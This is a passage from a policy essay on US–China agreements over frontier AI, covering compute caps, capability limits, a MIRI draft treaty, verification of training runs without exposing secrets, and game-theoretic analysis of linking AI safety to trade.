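If the best guess is right, a cap of 10²⁵ operations would after two years admit a model that originally needed 10²⁷, ten times the old American reporting threshold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a higher figure, which would compound to a factor of 3,600 over two years.

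These numbers are uncertain. An Epoch AI article calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and notes a criticism that one of its author's earlier estimates could be up to nine times too fast. The past rate may also be a poor guide to the rate under a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 could have come from two changes that help more as training runs get larger. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In small experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. If much of the measured progress came from training larger models, a cap that stopped this growth would also slow the drift.

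Better data, especially through distillation, could still make models under a training limit more capable. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from while using only 3% of the computation. A cap on new training leaves existing models in place, and developers could use them to train models that stay under the limit.

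At the best-guess rate, governments would have to lower the cap tenfold every year to hold capability steady. France and Germany instead pushed to raise the EU AI Act's threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). By April 2026, people expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, and the European Commission had not committed to changing it, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). Raising the threshold makes sense if the aim is to pick out the few largest models of the day, but a cap meant to keep everyone below a fixed level of danger has to come down.

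Reasoning at run time further weakens the link between training and capability. A model can now work through many steps before it answers, or try many answers and choose the best, and the threshold doesn't include this computation. GPT-5 probably took less computation to train than GPT-4.5 but does better on a range of tests, including one of PhD-level science questions, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarizes a finding that, on some benchmarks, reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer. To illustrate the loophole, Ansari describes a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it can use more computation for each answer.

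*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that researchers disagree about whether to count run-time computation toward the threshold. Counting it is awkward because it depends on what each user asks for, whereas a training run ends with a definite total. Barnett (2026) suggests in *The Closing Window* that this would be less of a problem if a model needed a huge amount of run-time computation to become dangerous, because only large data centers could supply it and an agreement would already cover those.

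Rules on running models might fill the gap, but they are weakest in the case where rival states would need them most, when a highly capable state runs the model itself. Ansari rated 20 possible ways to monitor, verify or control the use of models, and none was adequate in that case, though companies already run the underlying technology for 15 of them commercially.

### Limits on what a model can do

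Training computation is only a stand-in for the dangerous abilities that worry governments, so a more direct agreement would forbid those abilities. It might ban models that can do AI research without people, break into well-defended networks or help a novice make a pathogen. The rivals could compete over everything else, including very large models without those abilities.

How much the rivals would give up depends on which ability they restrict. Both countries have renounced biological weapons by treaty, and neither stands to gain much from a model that helps amateurs make pathogens. A narrow biological limit would therefore leave nearly all of their competition unrestricted, though it might hinder some vaccine and drug research. A limit on hacking would restrict the military use that depends most on the newest models, and a limit on automated AI research would close off what may be the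 fastest way to gain a lead. In those two cases the same ability provides both the advantage and the danger, so a line drawn between abilities can't separate them.

Measurement is a problem for all three. Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to limit capability, but that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. A government could test the finished model instead, but by then it may be impossible to get rid of. Barnett explains that ordinary training leaves many copies on many chips, that the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, and that nobody knows how to prove to another state that every copy is gone. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few can run it, so governments that learned only after training that a model crossed the line would have to monitor everyone who might have a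 copy.

A model can also pass its test and become dangerous afterwards. Ansari notes that a fairly modest model can become a powerful agent once someone connects it to tools and gives it a lasting memory. Barnett's definition covers such changes by counting a model as "catastrophically dangerous" if someone could modify it to cause catastrophic harm or to help build a system that would. But a definition that broad might eventually cover most good coding models, and therefore much of the economic competition.

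Because automated research arrives gradually, it is hard to use as a treaty limit or as a red line for sabotage. Epoch AI tracked work on the code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Contributors completed very demanding work on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8% a year later. Epoch AI interprets the increase as a sign that AI was helping. Barnett adds that people may not recognize this ability as dangerous, since a model that speeds up research looks less alarming than one that can attack a power grid.

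### A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The treaty text by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is meant to avoid the measurement problem. It aims to prevent a capability, superintelligence, by limiting computation and research. The treaty presumes that anyone who breaks those limits without authorization was trying to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove what the model could have done.

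| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training above 10²⁴ operations | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medicine |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Training below 10²² | Free |
| Further training of existing models above 10²³ | Banned |
| Running existing models | Free, but groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s must be in monitored facilities |
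| Research on better general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites, or on better AI chips | Banned or monitored |
| Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or robotics | Free and encouraged |

The ban would cover training runs of a size that companies were already carrying out in 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model, three times the limit of 10²⁴, and by the middle of that year between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit. Their owners could keep running them, but could train each one further with only about a thirtieth of the computation used to train V3.

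The draft would leave room for military competition despite its strictness. It limits training, chips and research but does not specifically ban any military use, and it allows less intrusive inspection at sensitive sites. An army could put existing models into its command systems and train small models for its drones.

The treaty would limit economic competition more. Hospitals and factories could keep adopting AI, but companies could no longer race to sell ever better general-purpose models. The treaty would also restrict research on better AI chips and let the United States and China limit how many chips the world makes. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead and that industry and financial markets would bear costs. Either country's inspectors could refuse a medium-sized training run, so each would have some power over the other's ordinary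 AI projects and could misuse it to hold back a competitor.

The cap on computing power can hold for long only if the research that erodes it stops or slows sharply, which explains the draft's seemingly extreme ban on research. If the computation needed for a given result fell tenfold each year, what takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in two years. The draft leaves that amount unsupervised, and 16 H100s could do it in a week. Even if the requirement fell only threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, the same chips would by then need less than three months.

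The draft also allows for lowering the cap. The head of the treaty's technical body could do so immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it. The United States and China, the council's first members, would each have a veto, so either could block a tighter limit if it expected to lose more from it.

The draft treaty lets people run existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not obviously seem able to help much in creating superintelligence. In August 2026, Barnett still regarded existing systems as safe enough to run. But the skills behind the Astra models' original security research might soon transfer to AI research. If they do, the treaty would have to supervise how people use models as well as how they train them, which would mean inspecting much of the economic activity it now leaves free.

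### Sharing some kinds of safety research

The most modest line separates safety work that rivals can do together from work that each should keep to itself, and puts no limit on what either country builds. American and Chinese researchers already do some safety work together. Since 2017, China has been the most common foreign partner of American authors of AI safety papers, though most of those papers have no foreign author.

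Bucknall and colleagues judged four areas of work by how far cooperation might advance dangerous capabilities worldwide, help a rival catch up or pull ahead, expose sensitive information, or give someone an opening to do harm. The areas were:

- Verification: ways to check claims about AI, such as how much computation a training run used.
- Protocols: agreed procedures and definitions, such as what counts as an AI incident.
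- Infrastructure: shared computers and software for safety research.
- Evaluations: tests of what a model can do and how safely it behaves.

| Area | Advances capabilities worldwide | Helps a rival | Exposes secrets | Opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
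| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Bucknall and colleagues judge protocols the most suitable area for cooperation between rivals and infrastructure the least. A shared computing cluster can be used to train a dangerous model as easily as to study one, and a partner might hide a backdoor in it. Joint work on verification carries a similar risk, because a state could plant a flaw that would later let it fake compliance. They suggest developing verification tools in public and paying people to find the flaws.

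Evaluations can give rivals an advantage because testers try to get the best possible performance out of a model, and the techniques they use also make the model more useful. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products.

The ratings are expert judgments, and Bucknall and colleagues did not try to compare the benefits of cooperation in each area. That omission matters for protocols, which are safe to share largely because they contain what both sides already know. A common definition of an incident would still help Washington and Beijing keep their September promise to alert each other to serious incidents. But a definition doesn't make any model safer, and governments sometimes use standards to favor their own companies.

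Risk also varies within a single area of cooperation, such as testing. Rivals could jointly test whether models produce false or biased statements while revealing little. Joint tests of hacking or biological abilities would teach them more about shared catastrophic risks, but would also draw on knowledge that each government keeps secret. Sharing the testing software but not the sensitive test material would partly solve this problem. The British and Singaporean governments' AI safety bodies have both released such software, and an international network of safety institutes has used it in a joint trial.

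## Whether rivals could check such a line without exposing their secrets

A cap on training computation helps only if each government is confident that the other is keeping to it. Inspecting data centers could provide that confidence, but inspectors looking for a forbidden training run would also see how a country builds its best models and which chips its armed forces depend on. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this side effect of inspection is the main obstacle to arms control.

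For a deal to work, inspection must reveal enough to catch cheating in time, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If inspection revealed only whether a state was cheating, they reason, a suspicious state could ask for more of it until cheating was hopeless, and an honest state would have no reason to refuse.

### How much inspection is enough, and how much is too much

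In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could arm in secret while the other watches. The secret effort has a chance q of succeeding in any given period, and success becomes known at once. If the effort doesn't succeed, the watcher still detects it with probability d. Either way, the cheater then loses L, the benefit it was getting from the deal. Success brings a prize of G, and trying costs c. If we leave out the discounting of future payoffs, the state keeps the deal when:

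[q + d(1 − q)] × L ≥ q × G − c

Suppose, purely for illustration, that q = 0.1, L = 10 and c = 1. If the prize is 60, the right side is 5 and the left side is 1 + 9d, so the watcher needs at least a 44% chance of detection. If the prize is 90, it needs 78%. Suppose also that any inspection with a detection rate above 60% would reveal so much that the watcher would do better to attack or outbuild the other state. A deal is then possible with the smaller prize but not with the larger one. An AI system that promised lasting dominance would be a very large prize, so an agreement about it would need especially close inspection.

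Some deals need no inspectors. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, limited battleships, which took years to build in open yards where spies could see them. The same powers failed to limit aircraft, partly because factories could switch quickly from civilian planes to military ones. Inspections could have caught such a switch, but Britain feared they would reveal how low its military stocks had fallen.

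The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 needed inspectors because the missiles it covered were small and mobile. American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere, at any time, then decided they could not accept such inspections at home. They later devised a sensor for a Soviet missile plant that showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the technical details of the others. Fujimoto and Benz describe radiation equipment that could distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, and they point out that AI has no equivalent physical measurement.

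Governments can misread a refusal to allow inspections, as Iraq's case shows. In the 1990s, Iraq obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that both concealed his weapons programs and protected him. Iraq had suspended those programs by 1996, but inspections still threatened Saddam's safety because the United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. The United States took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons. A government that kept foreign inspectors out of a data center might be hiding a forbidden training run, or it might only be protecting other military work.

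### Why some technologies are easier to inspect

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask which technologies make this trade-off worst. They say that calling a technology dual use explains little, because nearly everything has both civilian and military uses. They instead grade each technology on distinguishability, which is how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and on integration, which is how widely the armed forces and the economy use it.

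To grade distinguishability, they ask four questions:

- Do the military and civilian versions look different?
- Do countries develop and manufacture them in different ways?
- Do the armed forces deploy theirs in recognizable patterns?
- How quickly could someone convert a civilian version for military use?

Integration depends on how many tasks the technology performs and how cheap each additional unit is. Low distinguishability means inspectors have to look more closely, and high integration makes a close look more dangerous because they will see things unrelated to the treaty. Together, the grades for distinguishability and integration give four predictions.

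| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Best prospects, since little inspection is needed and it reveals little (2 episodes, including long-range rockets after 1970) | Modest prospects, since states can rely on their own intelligence or restrict what inspectors see (16 episodes, including warships and tanks) |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Modest prospects, since inspection has to be intrusive but states can tolerate it (6 episodes, including nuclear technology) | A "dead zone", since the necessary inspections would reveal too much (5 episodes, including cyber weapons and drones) |

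The dataset covers 24 weapons technologies. It has 29 episodes because some technologies changed category as they developed.

Around 1970, it became possible to check limits on long-range missiles without inspections. When the superpowers discussed a missile freeze in 1964, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its space program and its nuclear missiles. The United States therefore wanted to inspect both, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s, space launchers had grown larger and still flew from well-known sites, while the armed forces had moved their missiles into hardened silos. American intelligence could now tell launchers from missiles, Washington stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I).

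Coe and Vaynman instead credit the same success to better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe reply that American intelligence had already located the main Soviet space facilities by 1962 but had trouble telling what they were for. I find that persuasive for the launch sites. But the United States also had to count silos across a huge country, so it probably needed both the satellites and the visible difference.

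In space, by contrast, military and civilian uses became harder to tell apart. Early satellites did few things, and observers could tell what most of them were for. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and both armed forces and businesses relied on satellites. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the US Space Shuttle, which the Americans considered civilian, and the United States would not accept the inspections that might have settled the dispute. Bad relations can't fully explain the failures, because the last round of talks failed in the same years that the superpowers agreed to intrusive inspections of missiles.

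Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Under the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), international inspectors therefore have to go inside. States accept this partly because nuclear technology has few uses, so a plant reveals little about their tanks or aircraft. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they also saw that inspections would reassure Moscow that Bonn was not building a bomb. The precedent has a serious weakness for AI because the treaty's compulsory inspections apply to states without nuclear weapons. The superpowers did not have to open their own weapons programs to each other.

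The theory fits these cases well, but Vaynman and Volpe graded each technology themselves from historical case studies, using their judgment when its features suggested different grades. The most promising category contains only two episodes, both involving the same two superpowers. They count five of the 29 episodes as neither supporting nor contradicting the theory.

The dataset also leaves out components, production equipment and technologies that only support weapons. Vaynman and Volpe quickly graded some of these and rated semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and widely used, which would put them in the dead zone. They excluded such technologies because states had little to gain from limiting them, so counting the absence of agreements as evidence would have made the theory look stronger than it is. States might gain a great deal from limiting frontier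 AI. The dataset therefore has no good precedent, successful or failed, for controlling a technology like AI chips.

### Applications, models and training clusters

Vaynman and Volpe put military AI in the dead zone. They expect any sign of its purpose to be buried in source code, and states to refuse access to that code because it could expose other weapons and commercial products. They suggest that governments regulate behavior instead of capabilities, because others can observe what a state does with a technology more easily than what it possesses. But governments could then respond only after the damage is done, which may be tolerable for a border incident but is a poor way to prevent a catastrophe.

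Their verdict treats AI as one thing. Applications, models and the clusters of chips that train models differ enough to need separate answers.

Most military applications do fall in the dead zone, where checking compliance would expose too much. To check that a person had approved an AI-assisted strike, as the Shenzhen understanding would require, China would need records from inside American command systems. These are among the most sensitive military records, and watching the strike itself would reveal almost nothing about how the decision was made. The two governments can still keep such a promise out of self-interest, but neither can check that the other is keeping it.

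Models are even harder to check, because converting one from civilian to military use may take only new instructions. If a rule instead covered what a model can do, whoever uses it, inspectors wouldn't have to determine its purpose, but they would have to test it. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of ways to verify AI agreements, the owner might give inspectors a weaker model to test, and existing chips may not be secure enough to stop a well-resourced state from doing this. Even with a secure test, evaluators can't yet reliably measure what the best models can do.

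Training clusters look more promising, because a large one fills a building with expensive chips and needs a great deal of electricity and cooling. A cap on training would also cover both military and civilian runs, so inspectors wouldn't have to tell them apart. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the years between the world wars, a ban on all motor vehicles. Inspectors wouldn't have had to tell army trucks from civilian ones, but every country would have had to give up its trucks. Under a compute cap, countries would give up much less, because it would rule out only the largest training runs.

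The work done inside the building is hard to check and falls in the dead zone. The operator can use software to switch chips between training and serving customers, who may include businesses, scientists and intelligence agencies. Rivals can see and count large clusters from outside, as they can warships, but the owners do not want visitors.

Governments could keep large training runs in dedicated sites with no customers and no defense work. As at a nuclear plant, inspectors would have to come inside but would find fewer unrelated secrets. Companies could no longer move chips freely between training and serving paying users. They would still have to protect their training methods, which are among their most valuable secrets.

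### Better monitoring can mean better spying

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman, 2021) points out that better monitoring technology doesn't always make agreement easier. Tools that let inspectors learn more from less access seem to let rivals check compliance without exposing their secrets, but the same tools also help a state gather harmful information. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) extends this argument to AI.

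Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, considers a modest agreement in which the United States and China would declare training runs above a certain size in advance and let a joint body monitor them. Neither would have to stop. He assumes both want to avoid surprises. A leader that expected a short lead to become permanent would have no reason to join.

Even this agreement could reveal a lot. A series of bare compliance reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures could show how reliable a country's computing is. An analyst could combine either kind of record with satellite images, electricity use and job advertisements, and could store the data until a better AI system could study it. The inspected state has to allow for what its rival might infer years later.

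Daley thinks these problems make one another worse. A state that fears spying shares less, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement at home use that doubt to demand stricter checks, and stricter checks increase the fear of spying. How much doubt to accept is a political decision that no instrument can settle. In the 1963 test ban talks, for example, Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven.

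Daley's remedy is "filterability". The monitoring system should separate the compliance signal from the secrets around it, and the inspected state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. A promise that inspectors will ignore what they weren't sent to see is not enough. The INF sensor worked roughly this way. For AI, Daley cites recent research that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but he says nobody has shown that such methods would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state.

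The cycle he describes is plausible, though I doubt it affects all monitoring equally. Spy satellites worked very well for both monitoring and spying, and by Coe and Vaynman's account they made SALT I possible. They would have flown even without a treaty, so signing one exposed little new. The same is true of satellite pictures of data centers. The cycle is most dangerous for checks that need the inspected state's cooperation, such as network records and visits. Ben Harack, who is more hopeful than Daley, argued in Lawfare in April 2026 that verifying AI agreements without exposing secrets is possible, though not trivial.

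### What the technical work has shown

Physical inspection of data centers is the most mature method. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as ready to use now, but finds that the methods offering the highest assurance are not yet feasible. Inspectors can count chips and see how they are connected, but not what the chips are computing.

Several researchers are trying to infer from a datacentre's electricity use whether it is training AI. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a whole facility's power use. Chips that train a model together work in step, so their power use has a regular pulse, about once a second in one example. Answering many separate users produces no such pulse. A meter outside the building might detect the pulse while revealing little else. But the site's electrical equipment can suppress a narrow band of frequencies, which would hide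 any pulse within that band.

Other studies look at individual chips. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the current flowing into an Nvidia H200, including some taken while training was hidden in work declared as serving users. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines how much secret computation could hide behind an honest-looking energy reading. Its measurements on Nvidia A100 chips agreed to within 2–3% when repeated on three more A100s. Differences between chip generations, firmware versions and cooling systems are probably larger, but the study did not measure them. Both papers report useful results, but from laboratory tests in which no state was trying to defeat the measurements.

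The fullest design for rival states comes from Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper from June 2026. Cankaya assumes the worst on both sides. The inspected government may be colluding with all its companies to cheat, and the inspecting government may be trying to steal models. The system works in four steps:

1. Devices on the data center's network cables record what goes in and out.
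2. The inspecting state receives only a hash of each record, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the record. The records themselves stay with the operator.
3. Later, the inspecting state picks some records at random, and the operator has to enter them into a sealed computer with no outside connection.
4. That computer reruns the work and reports only what both sides agreed in advance, such as whether it was permitted.

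Both sides use their own equipment and compare results, so neither has to trust a chip that the other made. Random checks can also be very effective. If the inspecting state checks 1% of the records and a cheater needs 500 forbidden jobs, the chance that all 500 escape detection is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, assuming a check always detects a forbidden job.

Checks will sometimes go wrong. Cankaya expects such a system to screen millions of jobs a day. If one check in every 100,000 were wrong, a million checks would produce ten false alarms daily. If governments treated each alarm as a violation, the agreement would soon collapse, but if they dismissed them all, a cheater could pass off violations as faults. Cankaya wants governments to agree beforehand on how to investigate alarms, but has not worked out the procedure. The system is still only a design, although Cankaya thinks engineers could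 in principle build it from existing parts.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a device that would do the recording. It does not address the problem of undeclared computers, which recording at declared sites cannot solve.

Zero-knowledge proofs may eventually replace the sealed computer. Such a proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a laboratory could prove that a training run stayed under the cap without showing how it trained the model. *Zero knowledge verification* (2026) estimates that a deployable proof of concept is about three years away and lists 13 unsolved problems. Purpose-built verification chips would take six to ten years.

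*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six overlapping layers of verification, so that a cheater would have to defeat several at once. At the time, many of the technologies did not exist or had not faced serious attempts to break them. Later work has produced better measurements and more detailed designs, but no public test in which a capable state tried to cheat a complete system. Political obstacles have received even less attention. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), for example, assesses only the technical feasibility of methods and sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems.

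### What the United States and China could check today

Each government could now check roughly how many very large AI data centers the other has and how big they are. It could do much of this with its own satellites and intelligence, and confirm the results with occasional visits. An agreement to declare very large training runs would be harder to check, but visits, chip counts and power readings would make it risky to hide a run at a known site. Neither government could verify a limit on what models can do or on how armies use them.

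Rivals' ability to catch a secret site depends on where they set the cap. At the chip speeds that Scher and colleagues assume, a run of 10²⁴ operations would need 384 H100 chips to finish in a month, few enough to hide in an ordinary server room. A run of 10²⁶ operations would need 38,400 chips, which would fill a large industrial site. A high cap is much easier to check than the strict one in their draft treaty, but it also permits more dangerous models.

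Checks also need to be fast. Daley points out that detecting a forbidden run after someone has copied the finished model provides information but no warning. A month-long run leaves little time to notice a suspicious reading, request a visit and argue about access. Uppsala University (2026) proposes that unusual computing activity should trigger inspections automatically, because states have historically been unwilling to demand them when a great power protected the suspect. The United States and China are both great powers, so each would have to agree in advance to let an automated alert trigger an inspection by the other. Uppsala University (2026) also compared 31 arms control agreements and found that reporting rules would transfer to AI fairly well, but that deep access to systems and training data would be much harder to carry out and justify.

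So rivals could today check a separation between a small number of enormous training runs and everything else. This would leave most military and economic uses of AI free from inspection, as a government that wants to keep competing would prefer. But as training becomes more efficient, the same models could be trained at ever smaller sites, so the separation would last only if governments also restricted research on algorithms, which can be done on a whiteboard. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes its work on checking such restrictions as early-stage.

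## Bargaining over several issues at once or one at a time

Issue linkage means making conduct or concessions on one issue depend on another. Suppose American and Chinese inspectors could monitor each other's few largest training runs and nothing else. Either government could still turn the inspectors away until it got what it wanted on tariffs, chips or Taiwan. Linkage can tie AI safety to the wider rivalry even where the technology allows them to be separated, but it can also sustain a safety agreement that would collapse on its own.

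### Tactical and substantive linkage

In *Why Collaborate?*, Haas (1980) distinguished tactical linkage, in which a negotiator joins two issues only to gain a bargaining advantage, from substantive linkage, in which what happens on one issue affects the other.

President Richard Nixon's textile dispute with Japan, described in *Entangling Alliances* (Musgrave, 2010), is a clear case of linking unrelated issues as a bargaining tactic. Between 1969 and 1972, Nixon got Japan to limit its textile exports by linking them to the return of Okinawa, a Japanese prefecture that the United States still occupied. Chips and frontier models, by contrast, are related because developers need the chips to train the models.

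Haas thought that governments regroup issues as they learn more about causes and effects. If officials become convinced that ordinary coding agents speed up frontier research, they have a reason to discuss the two together, whatever their bargaining tactics. Such convictions can also fade. Haas noted that experts largely agreed about nuclear energy in the 1950s and 1960s, when the few dissenters had no part in making policy, but that experts were openly divided by the time he wrote.

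Stein (1980) used simple two-player games in *The Politics of Linkage* to show that a state can use linkage as a threat or as an exchange. In an exchange, which he called mutual linkage, both states escape an outcome that each thinks worse than some available alternative. Stein also pointed out that a threat's credibility depends partly on whether the threatened act is reversible. A halt to chip sales is reversible, for example, unlike the killing of a hostage.

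An exchange works when each side cares more about what it receives than about what it gives up. The values below are invented.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| China makes safety commitments | +5 | −2 |
| The United States loosens chip controls | −3 | +6 |
| Both together | +2 | +4 |

China and the United States would both gain if China made the commitments in exchange for the United States loosening the controls, though neither would make its concession for nothing. Folmer and von Mouche's *Analysing the Folk Theorem for Linked Repeated Games* gives a real example of such a package, a deal between the European Union and Russia that covered membership of the World Trade Organization and participation in the Kyoto climate agreement.

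Concern for relative gains can prevent the exchange. If k is 1 in Grieco's formula, the American gain of 2 falls to 0 because China gains 2 more than the United States. At any higher k, the United States would reject the package.

### How one agreement can support another

Linkage can also help after the signing, when no court can make either state keep its word. Suppose that two states cooperate on some issue in every period, and that cooperation ends for good if one of them cheats. The cheater makes a one-off gain, G, and then loses L in every later period. Let d be the weight a state puts on the next period compared with the present one, somewhere between 0 and 1. The later losses are worth L × (d + d² + d³ + …), which adds up to d/(1 − d) × L. Cooperation therefore lasts if:

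G ≤ d/(1 − d) × L

When d is 0.5, the multiplier is 1, so a state simply compares G with L.

| Agreement | Gain from cheating, G | Loss per period afterwards, L | Does it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | 2 | 5 | Yes, with 3 to spare |
| Frontier restraint | 5 | 3 | No, it falls short by 2 |
| Both, linked | 7 | 8 | Yes, with 1 to spare |

Under the linked agreement, a state that cheats on either issue loses cooperation on both. The trade agreement provides more deterrence than it needs, and the surplus makes up for the shortfall at the frontier.

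McGinnis (1986), in *Issue Linkage and the Evolution of International Cooperation*, proved that rivals in several repeated prisoner's dilemmas can link them to sustain cooperation in games where it would otherwise be irrational. Lohmann (1997), in *Linkage Politics*, says a game has a credibility surplus if the threat of losing future cooperation is stronger than needed to prevent cheating, and a credibility deficit if it is too weak. She extended linkage to governments that bargain at home and abroad at once, so that breaking a promise to a domestic group can bring down an international agreement, and vice versa.

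Linking agreements helps only if one of them has a surplus. Folmer and von Mouche prove that joining scaled copies of the same game adds nothing. For example, if the first frontier agreement were linked to a second with a G of 10 and an L of 6, both would still fail, because their combined G of 15 would exceed their combined L of 9.

McGinnis also warned that cooperation built on linkage is often "very brittle". Suppose a technical advance raises a state's gain from cheating on the frontier AI agreement from 5 to 7. If it cheated only on that agreement, it would still lose more than it gained, because it would lose 8. But since it would lose the trade agreement anyway, it might as well cheat on trade too. That brings its total gain to 9, which exceeds the loss, so both agreements collapse, even though the trade agreement would have lasted by itself.

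Patience matters as well. The next table returns to the original numbers and varies the weight on the future.

| Weight on the future, d | Separate agreements | Linked agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.29 | Neither lasts | Neither lasts |
| 0.29 to 0.47 | Only trade lasts | Neither lasts |
| 0.47 to 0.63 | Only trade lasts | Both last |
| Above 0.63 | Both last | Both last |

Linking issues therefore helps moderately patient governments and hurts less patient ones. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, expected leaders to discount the future more heavily in their final term, which Trump is now serving. A linked agreement between two patient leaders could also fail if an impatient successor replaced one of them, even if nothing about AI or trade had changed.

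Mistakes also do more damage under a linked agreement. States may disagree about what counts as cheating or be unable to detect it, and Oye lists both among the reasons that retaliation often works badly. If trade were part of the agreement, every false alarm from a verification system like Cankaya's could give a state a reason to start a trade war.

### Contests that add no restraint, and games with no next round

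A purely zero-sum contest weakens any agreement that includes it. In the earlier competition game, the states do no better when both show restraint than when both push. They would lose nothing if a deal to restrain themselves collapsed, so L is 0, but a state that pushed alone would still gain g. If g is 2, adding this contest to the linked agreement raises the total gain from cheating from 7 to 9 and leaves the loss at 8. The gain now exceeds the loss, so the agreement that held with two issues fails with three.

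Negotiators who want a safety agreement to last have a reason to keep battlefield rivalry out of it, even if they also want to limit that rivalry. But most real contests have some shared benefit. Chip sales, for example, earn money for American companies and give Chinese companies better hardware, so both countries would lose something if the trade stopped.

All of this reasoning assumes that the states will deal with each other again. According to Oye, a situation can be treated as a repeated game if the states expect to keep dealing with each other and if one round does not greatly change the payoffs in later ones. A surprise attack breaks the second condition when attacking is easier than defending, so it resembles a game played once. A rapid push for a decisive lead in AI would be similar.

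Oye saw linking issues as a partial remedy when states deal with each other only once on an issue. A government that fears a one-time loss if another country devalues its currency can threaten to retaliate over trade, which is ongoing. In the same way, a threat to trade might restrain a state that has only one chance to cheat on an agreement about frontier AI. But a decisive lead in AI, unlike a devaluation, might let a country dictate how its trading partners respond, and a catastrophe could end trade altogether.

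Even a small chance of such a lead could break the linked agreement. With the original numbers, a side that cheats on both issues gains 7 and loses 8 when it is punished. If cheating has more than a one in eight chance of putting the cheater beyond punishment, the expected loss falls below 7 and cheating is worthwhile. This leaves out the value of the lead itself, which would make cheating still more attractive. Linkage to trade is therefore more useful against gradual or limited cheating than against an attempt to gain such a lead, the kind of cheating that would matter most.

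### When separate agreements do better

Governments also leave agreements because circumstances change, even when no one has cheated. *Issue linkage versus Ringfencing in Trade Agreements* (Long, Richardson and Stähler, 2019) compares a package that a country must accept or leave as a whole with separate, "ringfenced" agreements. Its example of a package is the European Union, which did not let Britain keep free trade in goods while dropping the free movement of workers.

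In the model, two countries sign agreements before they know how each issue will affect them. Each country later learns privately whether each issue is good or bad for it, and an agreement ends if either country leaves. Suppose each issue is equally likely to benefit a country by 10 or harm it by some amount, independently of the other issue and of the other country's outcomes.

With separate agreements, a country leaves an agreement whenever its own news on that issue is bad. Each agreement survives a quarter of the time, so two are worth 2 × 0.25 × 10, or 5, to each country. In a package, a country may accept a bad result on one issue because of a good result on the other. If a bad result means a loss of 2, the package is worth 6.75 to each country, more than the separate agreements. If the loss is 8, the package is worth only 4.5, because countries stay in and bear heavy losses on the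 bad issue.

Long and colleagues find that packages do best when the issues have similar chances of success, and they advise against joining a likely success to a likely failure. That counts against attaching an untested agreement on frontier AI to a fairly secure agreement on, say, farm exports. They also note that a package becomes less attractive when its parts tend to fail together. A crisis over Taiwan would probably damage trade, chip sales and safety cooperation at the same time, so there would be no good result on trade to sustain the package.

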